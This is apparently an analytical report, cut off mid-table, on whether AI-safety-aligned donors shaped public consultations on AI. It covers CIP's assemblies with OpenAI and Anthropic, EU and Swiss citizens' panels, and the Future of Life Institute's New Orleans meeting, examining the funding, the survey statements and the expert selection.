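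CIP's other early pilots had no partner from the AI safety movement. One gathered opinions from participants in the White House's Summit for Democracy. In another, CIP worked with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs to adapt vTaiwan, an existing consultation process. A third was for Creative Commons, which publishes licences for sharing creative work and wanted to know how to respond when AI companies train on that work. In March 2024, Taiwan's ministry used CIP's method to hold a nationwide assembly on the integrity of information. Two months later Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, joined CIP as a senior research fellow. CIP also helped to staff two teams at the UK government's AI Safety Institute.

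Siddarth, Huang and Wang announced the launch of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) on the effective altruism movement's online forum and invited readers to collaborate. They listed catastrophic risks from technology alongside pandemics, climate change and plutocracy, and said they expected "productive worldview disagreements". In 2024, the year of Tallinn's two larger grants, CIP argued in an essay, "The AI Safety Paradox", that focusing solely on making individual models safe could make the wider system more dangerous. In *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, CIP warned of concentrated power, lost democratic freedom and the erosion of pluralism.

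This record does not rule out that a donor influenced a particular assembly. Many people in AI safety also worry about concentrated power, so CIP and its donors may simply agree about a lot. But if CIP had been afraid of offending safety-aligned donors, it would probably have chosen another title for the essay.

### CIP's rules on money and partners

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs entirely on charitable donations and currently accepts no money from commercial partnerships or contracts, according to its *Funding Partnerships*. Democracy Technologies reports that CIP took no funding from OpenAI or Anthropic and kept editorial control over both consultations. CIP recommends that companies seeking public input in future have an outside organisation run the process, under a written memorandum with clear partnership principles or another form of independent governance.

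These rules make it harder for a company to buy a convenient answer. They do little to address the critics' complaint, because Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute give the kind of charitable money the rules permit. Google, an AI developer, can also support CIP, but only as a donor. A rule aimed at philanthropists would have to cover different things, such as whether a funder may see the questions before participants do or ask for changes.

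### Money for other deliberation projects

The AI & Democracy Foundation funds and coordinates work on AI and democratic government. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give the foundation general support of $195,000 in 2025 and $338,000 in 2026, with up to $16,000 more if it raised money elsewhere. The $338,000 is about half of one per cent of the $63.64 million that the fund expected to distribute in its main 2026 round. Since the foundation is also a funder, some of Tallinn's money could reach deliberations that he had no part in choosing.

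The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute supported a workshop on AI and democracy in Seoul in July 2026, but does not give the amount. The Cooperative AI Foundation hosted the workshop with the Foresight Institute, another recipient of Tallinn's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendations for Foresight include $769,000 from Tallinn and $51,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, both for general support.

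Roughly fifty people came, including AI researchers, democracy practitioners and developers of deliberation software, so the workshop was not a mini-public. Catastrophic risk was a prominent topic. David Duvenaud, a co-author of a paper on how AI could gradually displace people from running companies and governments, put the odds that things go well at about one in five. Participants also voted on 33 statements in Polis, and agreed most widely that most current AI cooperation tools will fail under real political incentives.

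The foundation's account shows little sign that a sponsor steered the people who build deliberation tools. It describes advice on letting citizens check what an AI has drafted for them and on helping assembly members reflect, and it proposes no question for the public to answer. A sponsor could gain more from influencing these builders than from slanting a single jury, because their designs may shape many later consultations.

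Safety-aligned money is harder to find in plans for a global citizens' assembly on AI. In *OpenGovHub discussion*, Davies sets out five designs for worldwide deliberation, ranging from regional panels that feed into summits to a transnational assembly chosen by lot, but names no funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list has no grant to a global citizens' assembly or to Connected by Data, the British group where Davies works. In one design, an expert body would pay existing assemblies to take up AI topics and could also supply the expert input. The expert body would then have the same power over the agenda that critics attribute to donors.

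### How much of the field this covers

The table includes projects with no known safety-aligned money. It also includes OpenAI's grants to ten teams, because the company professes a safety mission.

| Project | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Who wrote the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP as a whole | Tallinn | $800,000 (2023–24) | General support | CIP |
| CIP as a whole | Ford Foundation | $100,000 (2023) | General support | CIP |
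| CIP's constitutions project | Tallinn | $500,000 (2024) | Tied to the project | CIP |
| CIP's alignment assemblies | Future of Life Institute | $150,000 (2023) | Tied to the project | CIP, with a different partner for most pilots |
| CIP's risk survey for OpenAI | One Project | Not published | Support for this survey | CIP |
| Rules for an Anthropic model | No separate funder named; Anthropic gave staff time | Not published | Training an experimental model | CIP and Anthropic |
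| Taiwan pilot | None named | Not published | Advice on government policy | CIP and the digital ministry |
| Creative Commons pilot | None named | Not published | Advice on AI training | CIP and Creative Commons |
| OpenAI's democratic inputs programme | OpenAI | $1 million (2023) | Ten experiments in public input | Ten teams, following OpenAI's call |
| Meta's Community Forum (2023) | Meta ran it; no outside funder named | Not published | Public views on generative AI | Meta, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team |
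| AI & Democracy Foundation | Tallinn | $533,000 (2025–26), plus a matching pledge | General support | Not a single process |
| Seoul workshop (2026) | Future of Life Institute | Not published | Meeting of specialists | Cooperative AI Foundation and Foresight Institute |

Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute together account for about $2 million of the published sums, less than 0.1% of the $2.88 billion on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of AI safety funding. Deliberation has been a very small part of what these donors support, though their money may matter a great deal to the few organisations that receive it.

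None of their grants in the table has a citizens' jury or a traditional citizens' assembly as its stated purpose. Democracy Technologies judged that the alignment assemblies CIP ran with OpenAI and Anthropic did not meet the usual standards for deliberative processes. It cited their focus on the United States, their uncertain effect on the companies and, in the Anthropic pilot, the decision to screen out people who knew nothing about AI.

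## Did the questions in alignment assemblies put catastrophe first?

No published grant specified what CIP should ask, but a designer who shares a donor's fears could emphasize them without being told to. What participants read is therefore better evidence than the grants. The best assembly to examine is the one that CIP ran for OpenAI in June 2023, because its questions were directly about the risks of AI. CIP also published the number of statements on each kind of risk and the order in which participants ranked them.

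### How participants voted

The Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,000 people who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region, and told them the results would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories. Over two weeks, participants used All Our Ideas, a wiki-survey platform, to finish a sentence about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public".

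All Our Ideas shows a participant two possible endings, such as that the AI does not pretend to be human and that nobody uses it to spread misinformation. The participant picks the better one, and another pair appears. The platform turns each statement's wins and losses into a priority score. A statement that wins half its contests scores about 50, and one that wins two-thirds scores about 67.

These scores show only how participants ranked the statements against each other. Someone who fears both unemployment and rogue AI still has to put one ahead of the other, so participants may also have worried about statements that scored low.

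Voting in pairs also makes it difficult for an organiser to push a topic to the top of the ranking just by adding statements about it. If CIP had filled half the survey with statements about AI taking over, many votes would have been between two of those statements. Each of those votes would have produced one win and one loss, pulling the topic's average score toward 50. Participants would still have read about takeover more often, which could have changed what they thought important and what they wrote themselves.

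CIP had plenty of opportunity to put catastrophe first, because it wrote about two-thirds of the 136 statements in the vote. It supplied 92 seed statements, and the other 44 were participants' submissions that passed moderation.

### Counting the statements

CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories. The table lists them by average priority score, from highest to lowest.

| Rank | Category | What it covers | Statements |
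|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | Human control and monitoring of AI | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | Whether people understand how AI behaves | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | Regulation, company accountability, managing risk | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | Scams, hacking, surveillance, weapons, misinformation | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Accuracy and reliability | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI | AI "taking over" or developing survival instincts | 10 |
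| 7 | Ecosystem | Monopolies, arms races, open source | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Unequal treatment of different groups | 14 |
| 9 | Social and economic | Jobs, inequality, democracy, the environment | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | Copyright, misleading sales claims, obeying the law | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | Privacy, child safety, toxic or manipulative output | 18 |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | Critical thinking, literacy, creativity | 3 |
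| 13 | Wellbeing | Mental and social health | 4 |
| 14 | Accessibility | Who can use AI and whom it affects | 9 |
| 15 | Non-interference | Fear of heavy-handed regulation | 3 |

Ten of the 136 statements, or 7 per cent, concern advanced AI. Twice as many concern society and the economy, and three times as many concern governance. The counts for all categories add up to 166, so some statements must belong to more than one.

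CIP does not say in the text of its report how many of the ten were seeds. Even if CIP wrote all ten, they would make up only 11 per cent of its 92 seeds, so at least 82 seeds were about something else.

The "Advanced AI" label may be too narrow, because misuse includes biological weapons and oversight includes whether people can control AI at all. Adding every statement in those two categories brings the total to at most 34 out of 136, or a quarter. This overcounts statements about catastrophe, since misuse also covers present harms such as scams, surveillance and misinformation.

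The ranking supports the critics slightly more. Of the 15 categories, 11 describe a type of risk and four concern how to deal with risks. Among the 11, advanced AI came third, behind misuse and unreliable output but ahead of discrimination and job losses. Participants therefore gave takeover a higher priority, on average, than two of the harms that ethics researchers most want the public to discuss. But CIP's survey contained more statements about each of those harms than about takeover, so the number of statements can't easily explain the result. The ranking doesn't show how large the gaps were.

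Participants wrote all five of the highest-scoring statements. The top statement, which scored 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too much on something they don't understand. The second, at 66, was a call for sufficient regulation. The other three were calls for controls on falsehoods, hate speech and violence; for AI that helps people instead of hurting them; and for protection against subversive uses. None of the five mentioned extinction or takeover. The exact order deserves little weight because statements that participants added late had less time to collect votes, which makes extreme scores in either direction more likely.

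The lowest score, 20, went to a demand to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild". A statement that AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons scored 35, the third lowest. This may not mean that participants rejected catastrophic risk, because the statement does not fit the sentence it was supposed to complete. Taken literally, supporting it meant wanting to make sure that AI models *are* dangerous. A participant could also be afraid of AI and find the comparison with nuclear weapons unhelpful. Harms from existing products also appeared near the bottom, with a statement about people becoming too attached to chatbots as partners or friends scoring 37.

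### What the count leaves open

The word "safe" in the prompt directed participants toward dangers and away from benefits, ownership and the question of whether companies should build these systems. In the AI industry "safety" often refers to catastrophe, but most Americans had little reason to read it that way in 2023. A person asked to make a car or a toy safe thinks of ordinary injuries. Participants' statements about hate speech, misinformation and dependence suggest that many understood the word in its everyday sense.

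CIP's focus on evaluations is a more serious problem. It chose its seeds so that they could lead to tests of AI models, and some risks are much easier to test for than others. Testing a model in a simulated task can show whether it seeks power, but no test of a model can show how many translators will lose their jobs. In its notes on the categories, CIP suggested model evaluations for power-seeking behaviour, but said that studying inequality and the environment would take social science. Critics might therefore expect a survey built around evaluations to emphasise takeover more than unemployment.

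The focus had this effect only weakly, if at all. The survey still included 21 social and economic statements, and the three categories that participants ranked highest were largely about institutions and public understanding. CIP acknowledged that people's main concerns went beyond what evaluations could measure and changed its recommendations accordingly.

The organisers' moderation worked against the fear of catastrophe in at least one case. CIP removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, irrelevant statements and anything it could not act on. Its example of the last kind was a participant's view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Someone afraid of extinction could have written that, but so could an illustrator who had lost her clients. Either way, participants never got to vote on whether AI development should stop. This control of the agenda suited OpenAI, and it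 excluded a position more radical than the pause that safety campaigners had demanded three months earlier. CIP gives no other example, so it is unclear how many similar statements it removed.

Six participants later met OpenAI at a roundtable. CIP chose them from the first people who volunteered, after brief conversations to check that they were serious and available. One said that ChatGPT might weaken people's ability to form their own opinions, much as satellite navigation had weakened their sense of direction. Another feared that AI would eventually make better decisions than people do, that governments would rely on it, and that citizens would lose control over their lives. This resembles the gradual loss of control that some safety researchers fear, but the speaker reached it by talking about dependence on tools that people already use, so the participants did not separate present harms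 from advanced AI as neatly as the categories do.

The final report did not emphasise extinction either. CIP's six recommendations covered monitoring AI systems after release, testing for overreliance, enforcing rules on acceptable use, publishing data on how people use AI, improving public understanding and giving the public more opportunities for input. CIP also criticised the Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that Anthropic, a safety-aligned company, uses to manage severe risks. CIP pointed out that the policy covered national security threats and models that copy themselves, but did not provide for monitoring everyday harms such as scams, disinformation or hate speech.

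Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) concludes that the public expanded the experts' agenda instead of just validating it. The foundation provides All Our Ideas and has an interest in showing that it works, but the five top statements support the claim. But nobody gave a similar group of Americans the same survey with different seeds, so the results can't show how the seeds affected what people wrote.

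### Rules for a chatbot

Anthropic and CIP asked a narrower question in their 2023 project, Collective Constitutional AI. They invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and had them vote agree, disagree or pass on proposed rules in Polis. The most widely accepted rules became the "constitution", or list of principles, for Anthropic's experimental model.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) lists all 21 seed statements and the labels the organisers used to keep them varied. The three labelled "existential risk related" are that the AI should not harm anyone, that it should be obedient to the user, and that it should not act in a way that might threaten humanity. Only the third is clearly about catastrophe. At least five of the 21 concern racism, equality or discrimination.

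The organisers added seed statements because participants in early trials had been confused about what to write. They also required each person to vote on 30 statements before adding one, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it meant the first contributors had read little except the organisers' examples. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made much difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and later participants saw mostly each other's suggestions.

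The final list gives some reason to doubt this. Nine of the 21 seeds appear among its 75 principles in the same or similar words. One of the nine is the rule against threatening humanity, which the organisers had based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Anthropic's concern about catastrophe therefore reached the public's list through a seed. But participants also wrote that AI should not rule people or wish to eradicate them. Some may have read the seed first, while others may have got the idea from films or the news.

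### The cost of consensus

Polis divided participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, the organisers multiplied the proportion of the first group likely to agree by the proportion of the second:

*Group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)*

If 90 per cent of each group agrees, the result is 0.81. If 95 per cent of one group agrees but only 60 per cent of the other, the result is 0.57. A statement therefore scores highly only if it has strong support in both groups.

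The organisers added the highest-scoring statements from the public to the new constitution until it contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's constitution. They expected training to work more reliably with a document of similar length and density. The lowest score accepted was 0.723, a cutoff that resulted from the target of 95 ideas and was not chosen as a fair standard of agreement.

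Two seed statements about social justice did not qualify. According to Democracy Technologies, 56 per cent of participants agreed that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and 25 per cent disagreed; 58 per cent agreed that it should address historical injustices and systemic biases, and 27 per cent disagreed. These figures may differ slightly from the final ones, because *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's announcement of the results, says its diagram of the votes uses data from before invalid participants and comments were removed.

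The two omitted statements had too little support to qualify, whatever their subject. To reach 0.723, a statement needed the support of at least 72.3 per cent of each group, and these had 56 and 58 per cent overall. The organisers had also written both statements themselves, which they would hardly have done if they wanted to keep social justice off the agenda. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but both statements were left out despite majority support.

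The rule is meant to protect minorities, but Polis defines them by how they vote, not by race, income or disadvantage. The survey company's data did not allow the organisers to balance the sample by race. A proposal made on behalf of a marginalised community could therefore fail because a quarter of the participants opposed it. Competing statements about the common good and individual liberty failed for the same reason, while a principle asking for the response that is "most acceptable" was included.

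A consensus rule may also favor catastrophe over questions of justice, because almost nobody wants an AI to eradicate humanity, whereas people disagree about who deserves priority and who should pay. Loi and colleagues object that extinction looks neutral because everyone opposes it. Their objection fits the consensus rule better than any of the seed statements.

Even so, catastrophe takes up little of the public's constitution. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints it beside the company's own. Of the public's 75 principles, the two closest to catastrophe are that the AI should not control, rule or lead humans and that it should not threaten or eradicate humanity. Others concern misinformation, scams, privacy, hate speech, sexual harassment and access for disabled people. Anthropic's version has 58 principles, and most of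 the last 15 concern threats to humanity or an AI's self-interest and desire for power. One is a question about which response is "less existentially risky for the human race".

Part of this difference comes from editing. Anthropic and CIP merged similar statements so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight, which reduced five statements about AI ruling, threatening or eradicating people to two principles. They also merged statements about bias and honesty, which participants had repeated even more. A count of principles therefore understates how often people raised popular subjects, including domination by AI. But Anthropic's document also repeats itself, and the public's version still gives much more space to everyday conduct.

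The experimental models reflected this to some extent. Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the public's principles with an otherwise identical one trained on Anthropic's. The two performed equally well in language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine areas tested, including disability. Replacing its own principles with the public's would have been a poor way for Anthropic to make its models more concerned with extinction.

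### Later questions

The other early assemblies had subjects that left little room for catastrophe. The Collective Intelligence Project and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs covered copyright, compensation, bias and public services. Someone could have raised extinction, but it would have had little to do with the Creative Commons question about AI training. Taiwan's 2024 assembly was about information integrity. The ministry's *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* records a debate about how far large platforms should regulate themselves and how far the government should supervise them.

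The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) chose its own topics for the Global Dialogues, its regular international survey. It had received its largest known safety-aligned grants by the end of 2024, so any influence they had on its questions should have appeared in the 2025 rounds. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarises seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, concentrates on trust, emotional support, companionship, children and work. Two-thirds of respondents used AI for emotional support at least once a month, for instance, and 55 per cent expected it to make good jobs harder to find.

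Some rounds may have asked about catastrophe in questions that a summary would leave out. But the headline findings are a sponsor's or organiser's best chance to draw attention to a cause, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used them to highlight chatbots and jobs. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that in the eighth round, CIP and Windfall Trust asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what economic future they wanted from AI, including how to share the wealth it creates. That question assumes AI will produce great wealth, but it focuses mainly on how to distribute it.

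### The consultation before the Paris summit

In late 2024 a group of French and international organisations consulted the public ahead of France's AI Action Summit. The report on the results, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), takes its title from the question they asked. More than 11,000 people took part, submitting 575 proposals and casting 121,325 votes. The participants were volunteers, so their answers don't represent the French population as a random sample might.

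Five organisations initiated the consultation: Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, the French Digital Council, the participation platform Make.org and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. The Future Society is the closest of the five to the AI safety movement, but its main role was in a separate consultation of more than 200 experts. Its own *Citizens and Experts Unite* says it led that consultation. The experts' priorities included international scientific cooperation on AI risks and shared standards for safe AI, along with education, the environment and AI projects in the public interest.

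The question put to citizens was how AI could serve the public good, which presupposed that it could. It mentioned neither risk nor safety. That suited the host government. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to move away from the focus on safety at earlier summits in Britain and South Korea and to convey optimism and opportunity.

Participants brought up the loss of control anyway. The idea with the highest support, at 86 per cent, was to monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society. It combined 34 proposals, many of them about keeping AI under human control, including one that urged people to "control AI before it controls us". This is evidence against the claim that safety-aligned sponsors have to plant such fears. The level of support does not show how many participants feared extinction, because the idea also covered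 human relationships, learning and decisions that people wanted to keep for themselves.

The organisers also treated opposition to AI differently from CIP, keeping 14 proposals to stop using the technology and reporting them together as one of nine controversial ideas. On the results page for *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, 49 per cent supported a call to stop using AI because of its "perverse uses" and 39 per cent opposed it. Another participant wanted an outright ban on the grounds that AI destroys jobs and creates misery, and 44 per cent agreed while 38 per cent disagreed. Both participants based their demands on harms they could already see. By removing a similar demand from the OpenAI survey, CIP may have excluded an opinion that was unrelated to extinction and had considerable support.

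### Laboratories and the limits of the question

Other critics accuse AI companies of narrowing public participation to the behaviour of their products while keeping the important decisions for themselves. Moats and Ganguly found signs of this in the grants OpenAI gave to ten teams. In *Why Most Efforts Towards "Democratic AI" Fall Short*, the Odyssean Institute argues more broadly that companies set the agenda, treat the public's answers as advice and end up with something close to market research. The institute promotes its own method of combining expert advice with citizen deliberation.

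The institute also criticises Collective Constitutional AI for leaving the public out of most of the development process. The public's principles affected one stage of training, and participants had no say over the data, the purpose of the model or whether Anthropic should build it. The institute concluded from some of their suggestions, such as a request for AI to be more convenient, that the organisers had not explained the task or the limits of language models well enough. The institute has an interest in promoting its own alternative, but the published rules support its main point about the agenda.

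CIP's moderators kept statements about values and excluded those about what the product could do. They rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so, and another that would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. These decisions were reasonable for compiling a list of training principles, but they meant that participants could say how the chatbot should speak and not who should have access to it or whom it should report to.

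OpenAI set tighter limits on participants in its more recent consultation on the Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their choices. They could write their own criteria for a good response, but they could not change the subject. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

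An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI had trained the model on human preference data, which may have affected how it interpreted the rules, so the figure calls for some caution. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Catastrophe, unemployment and the ownership of AI were not among them.

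OpenAI employees decided which changes to adopt, weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and practical constraints. The company says it is less likely to accept a change to its highest-level rules. It did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. There were some good reasons for a review, since people who judge one conversation at a time may not consider how the same rule could help someone manipulate millions of voters. But the review also left the company free to reject an answer it disliked.

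OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. The company is using the language of catastrophic risk to describe an exercise in which people compared chatbot responses.

Siddarth, a CIP founder, defends starting with the companies because they are already making decisions with serious consequences. But working with a willing company did not guarantee much influence. Democracy Technologies found that the Anthropic project had not directly affected any AI available to the public, and that OpenAI, in its response to the survey, named no specific steps it had taken as a result.

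This criticism fits the evidence from the laboratories' assemblies better than the claim that they put extinction first. The assemblies' limits also frustrated people on both sides of the argument about AI risk. A campaigner who wanted Anthropic to stop training more powerful models could not propose that as a rule for a chatbot, nor could a translator propose compensation for lost work.

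## Were briefing materials and expert panels one-sided?

People asked to rank an AI takeover against the loss of translators' jobs will probably want to read about the subject or question an expert first. Citizens' juries provide briefing materials and expert speakers for this. To show that a safety-aligned sponsor slanted them, a critic would first have to find a process in which that sponsor supplied any briefings or speakers.

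### Little to read and nobody to question

The online alignment assemblies appear to have made very little use of briefing materials or expert panels. Neither the Collective Intelligence Project's survey for OpenAI nor its project with Anthropic has a known briefing pack or expert panel. The closest thing to a briefing was the list of seed statements, most of which were unrelated to advanced AI.

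Critics who charge that safety-aligned sponsors pack expert panels can point to almost no cases. In other safety-sponsored work, no known grant from Jaan Tallinn or the Future of Life Institute had a citizens' jury as its stated purpose, and the Seoul workshop was a meeting of specialists.

The lack of experts is itself a weakness, because participants then rely on films, headlines and their own experience with chatbots. This is acceptable in a survey meant to record existing priorities, but it means that current news can affect the answers. The survey for OpenAI took place three months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, so a safety campaign could have influenced some participants even if the organisers did nothing to steer them.

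### Panels with other convenors

Governments and universities have run technology panels with a full programme of speakers. These panels show how much time catastrophic risk gets without a safety-aligned sponsor, and whether other organisers are more balanced.

In 2023 the British group Connected by Data set up the People's Panel on AI alongside the government's Bletchley Park summit on the dangers of advanced AI, in order to broaden the summit's focus. This was also agenda control, because a convenor who wants less discussion of catastrophe has as definite a view of what citizens should discuss as one who wants more. Connected by Data was at least open about its aim, so readers of the panel's conclusions could allow for it.

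Three other panels are better documented. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) is the official report. Petit and Oleart (2026) studied two panels connected with European Union policy, one on virtual worlds and one on AI, in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*.

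| | Swiss assembly on AI, 2025 | EU panel on virtual worlds, 2023 | Belgian panel on AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor | EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva | European Commission | Belgian foreign ministry, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council |
| Members | 40, over four days | 150, over three weekends | 60, over three weekends |
| Materials | Introductory lecture | Information kit, nine exhibition stands, a company's film | No initial briefing; 15 demonstrations; a list of books, films and series |
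| Speakers | An EPFL professor, two members of parliament and a representative of the association CH++ | Commission staff most of all, then academics, then companies and consultants | More than 40, largely from research, consulting and business |
| Session on catastrophic risk | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
| Result | 20 proposals | 23 recommendations | Nine "visions" |

### A university as host

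The organisers of the Swiss assembly had little control over its membership. They wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires, and 177 of the respondents were willing and able to attend for four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 people, balancing age, sex, education and political position. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such assemblies, designed the process.

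The organisers had much more control over what the members heard. On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, covered the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Two national politicians, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, then discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++. The official account of the programme includes no session on catastrophic risk or on biased decisions by AI systems.

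Yet 63 per cent of questionnaire respondents said they were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. More said the same about hacking and other malicious uses (81 per cent), and fewer about job losses (59 per cent) or unfair decisions (50 per cent). The response rate was only about 10 per cent, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Still, a fear that critics associate with safety-aligned donors was common among respondents whom a university had contacted by post.

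None of the 20 proposals is about preventing a loss of control over AI. Members asked for a label for human-made works, stronger copyright, a cybercrime task force, help with retraining and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. In the preamble, they did call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on its power to make decisions by itself. The members chose their own five issues from eight groups of topics, so the organisers didn't simply keep catastrophe off the list. But no speaker had explained loss of control, which makes it harder to write a concrete proposal about it.

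A reader could fairly suspect the host of bias. Salathé was both an organiser of the assembly and its main expert, and the centre shared the cost with a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Members then recommended long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. On average, they also left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with.

None of this proves steering. In the questionnaire, 57 per cent of respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, more than in any other type of organisation, so the members may already have been well disposed to EPFL. In an exit survey, 39 members gave the EPFL team an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. That score suggests the staff behaved neutrally, but it doesn't resolve the concern about missing speakers.

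### "Citizenwashing" in Brussels

Petit and Oleart make a much stronger accusation, calling the two EU-related panels "citizenwashing", meaning that the organisers used ordinary people to make existing policy look like what the public wanted. In their view, the policy served large technology companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Their main method was participant observation, which means attending an event and recording what happens from the inside. Both researchers attended every session of the two panels, followed the plenary meetings and sat in on as many working groups as they could. They compared notes with each other and with other observers, interviewed organisers, and talked to facilitators and members. They also built a database of the experts' employers, roles and sectors.

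This method picks up events that an official report would leave out. During the Belgian panel, one member pointed out that speakers on defence often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's violence against Palestinians. A moderator interrupted and moved on to somebody else, though the expert briefly returned to the point later. At the virtual worlds panel, organisers played a three-minute promotional film by the carmaker Renault, whose director for the "industrial metaverse" was an invited expert, and nobody presented an opposing view.

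Members of that panel also had trouble getting information in time to use it. They put questions to a committee of experts on the last day of the first weekend, after starting preliminary work on their recommendations. The experts had only a short time to answer, and they shared it with an improvisational theatre troupe that gave comic answers to the same questions. In the final working session of the last weekend, one member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse.

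The Commission asked what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", so members could discuss how to develop them but not whether to. The information kit's first example of a benefit was trying on clothes virtually while shopping online. Belgium's organisers similarly asked what Europe should do about AI as the technology developed, and stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China.

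The Belgian organisers gave members a list of books, films and television series instead of an initial briefing. It included books by senior Microsoft executives, the series *Black Mirror*, and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer kills most of a spaceship's crew. This science fiction, recommended by a government's organisers, was the closest any of the three programmes came to an extinction scenario. The more than 40 experts included no trade unions or digital rights groups, and none of them discussed the badly paid workers in poorer countries whose labour AI systems depend on. Present harms received less attention because of enthusiasm for investment, not concern about extinction.

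The most serious finding is that the Belgian panel's organisers changed the selection of experts for the last session because members had been more critical of AI in the early sessions than expected. The organisers wanted to "re-balance" the mood, although according to Petit and Oleart no expert had attacked AI head-on.

The results largely matched EU policy. More than a quarter of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds dealt with research, innovation, development and the labour market. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies. The Belgian members often referred to risks, but in their nine visions they emphasised Europe's place in the AI race, private investment and partnerships between government and business.

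Petit and Oleart establish that public authorities sponsored and controlled the panels, and they give detailed evidence of a slant. Their evidence that the slant changed the outcome is weaker. No similar group heard different speakers for comparison, and people who had never attended a panel might also have asked for more investment in European technology. The connection to large technology companies is the weakest part of the argument. It relies mostly on those companies' lobbying over EU law, and the company with the promotional film was a carmaker.

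Petit and Oleart's account may reflect their view that the panels serve a neoliberal agenda. Somebody who favoured the EU's policy might have described the same weekends as practical and well run. Petit and Oleart could also follow only the French-speaking groups in Belgium, and they rank the sectors that supplied experts to the virtual worlds panel without giving the numbers. Even so, their evidence is more specific than that in any known complaint about a safety-aligned sponsor's handling of a public panel.

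### The meeting in New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute did control the guest list and programme at the large gatherings it convened in its own name. In January 2026 it brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. None of the guests knew who else was coming until they entered the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge report reposted by the Institute for Family Studies. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, progressive organisers who had wanted Senator Bernie Sanders to run for president, and commentators from Donald Trump's movement.

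The institute chose these people by invitation. According to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the institute's Emilia Javorsky said it had deliberately left out leading industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk in favour of unions, religious groups and other civil society organisations. This account is second-hand, because Ground News summarises other outlets' reporting, but it fits the description of who attended. Ground News also calls the New Orleans gathering a "ratification meeting", which suggests that guests were approving an existing draft.

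Anthony Aguirre of the institute told guests in the opening talk that 95 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted regulation of AI, according to notes in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*. A facilitator who began a citizens' jury on regulation that way would fail the OECD's test of neutrality, but the remark was normal for a meeting to build a coalition. The forum, which works with religious groups, does not mention extinction when it describes the subject of the conference as the balance between AI that harms people, especially the young, and AI that helps humanity.

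### What the declaration covers

The meeting led to a declaration that the institute published in March. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, helped coordinate the project. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles in five groups, although AFP counted 34.

| Group | Principles | Examples |
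|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches; no superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No exploitation of children; labels on AI-made content |
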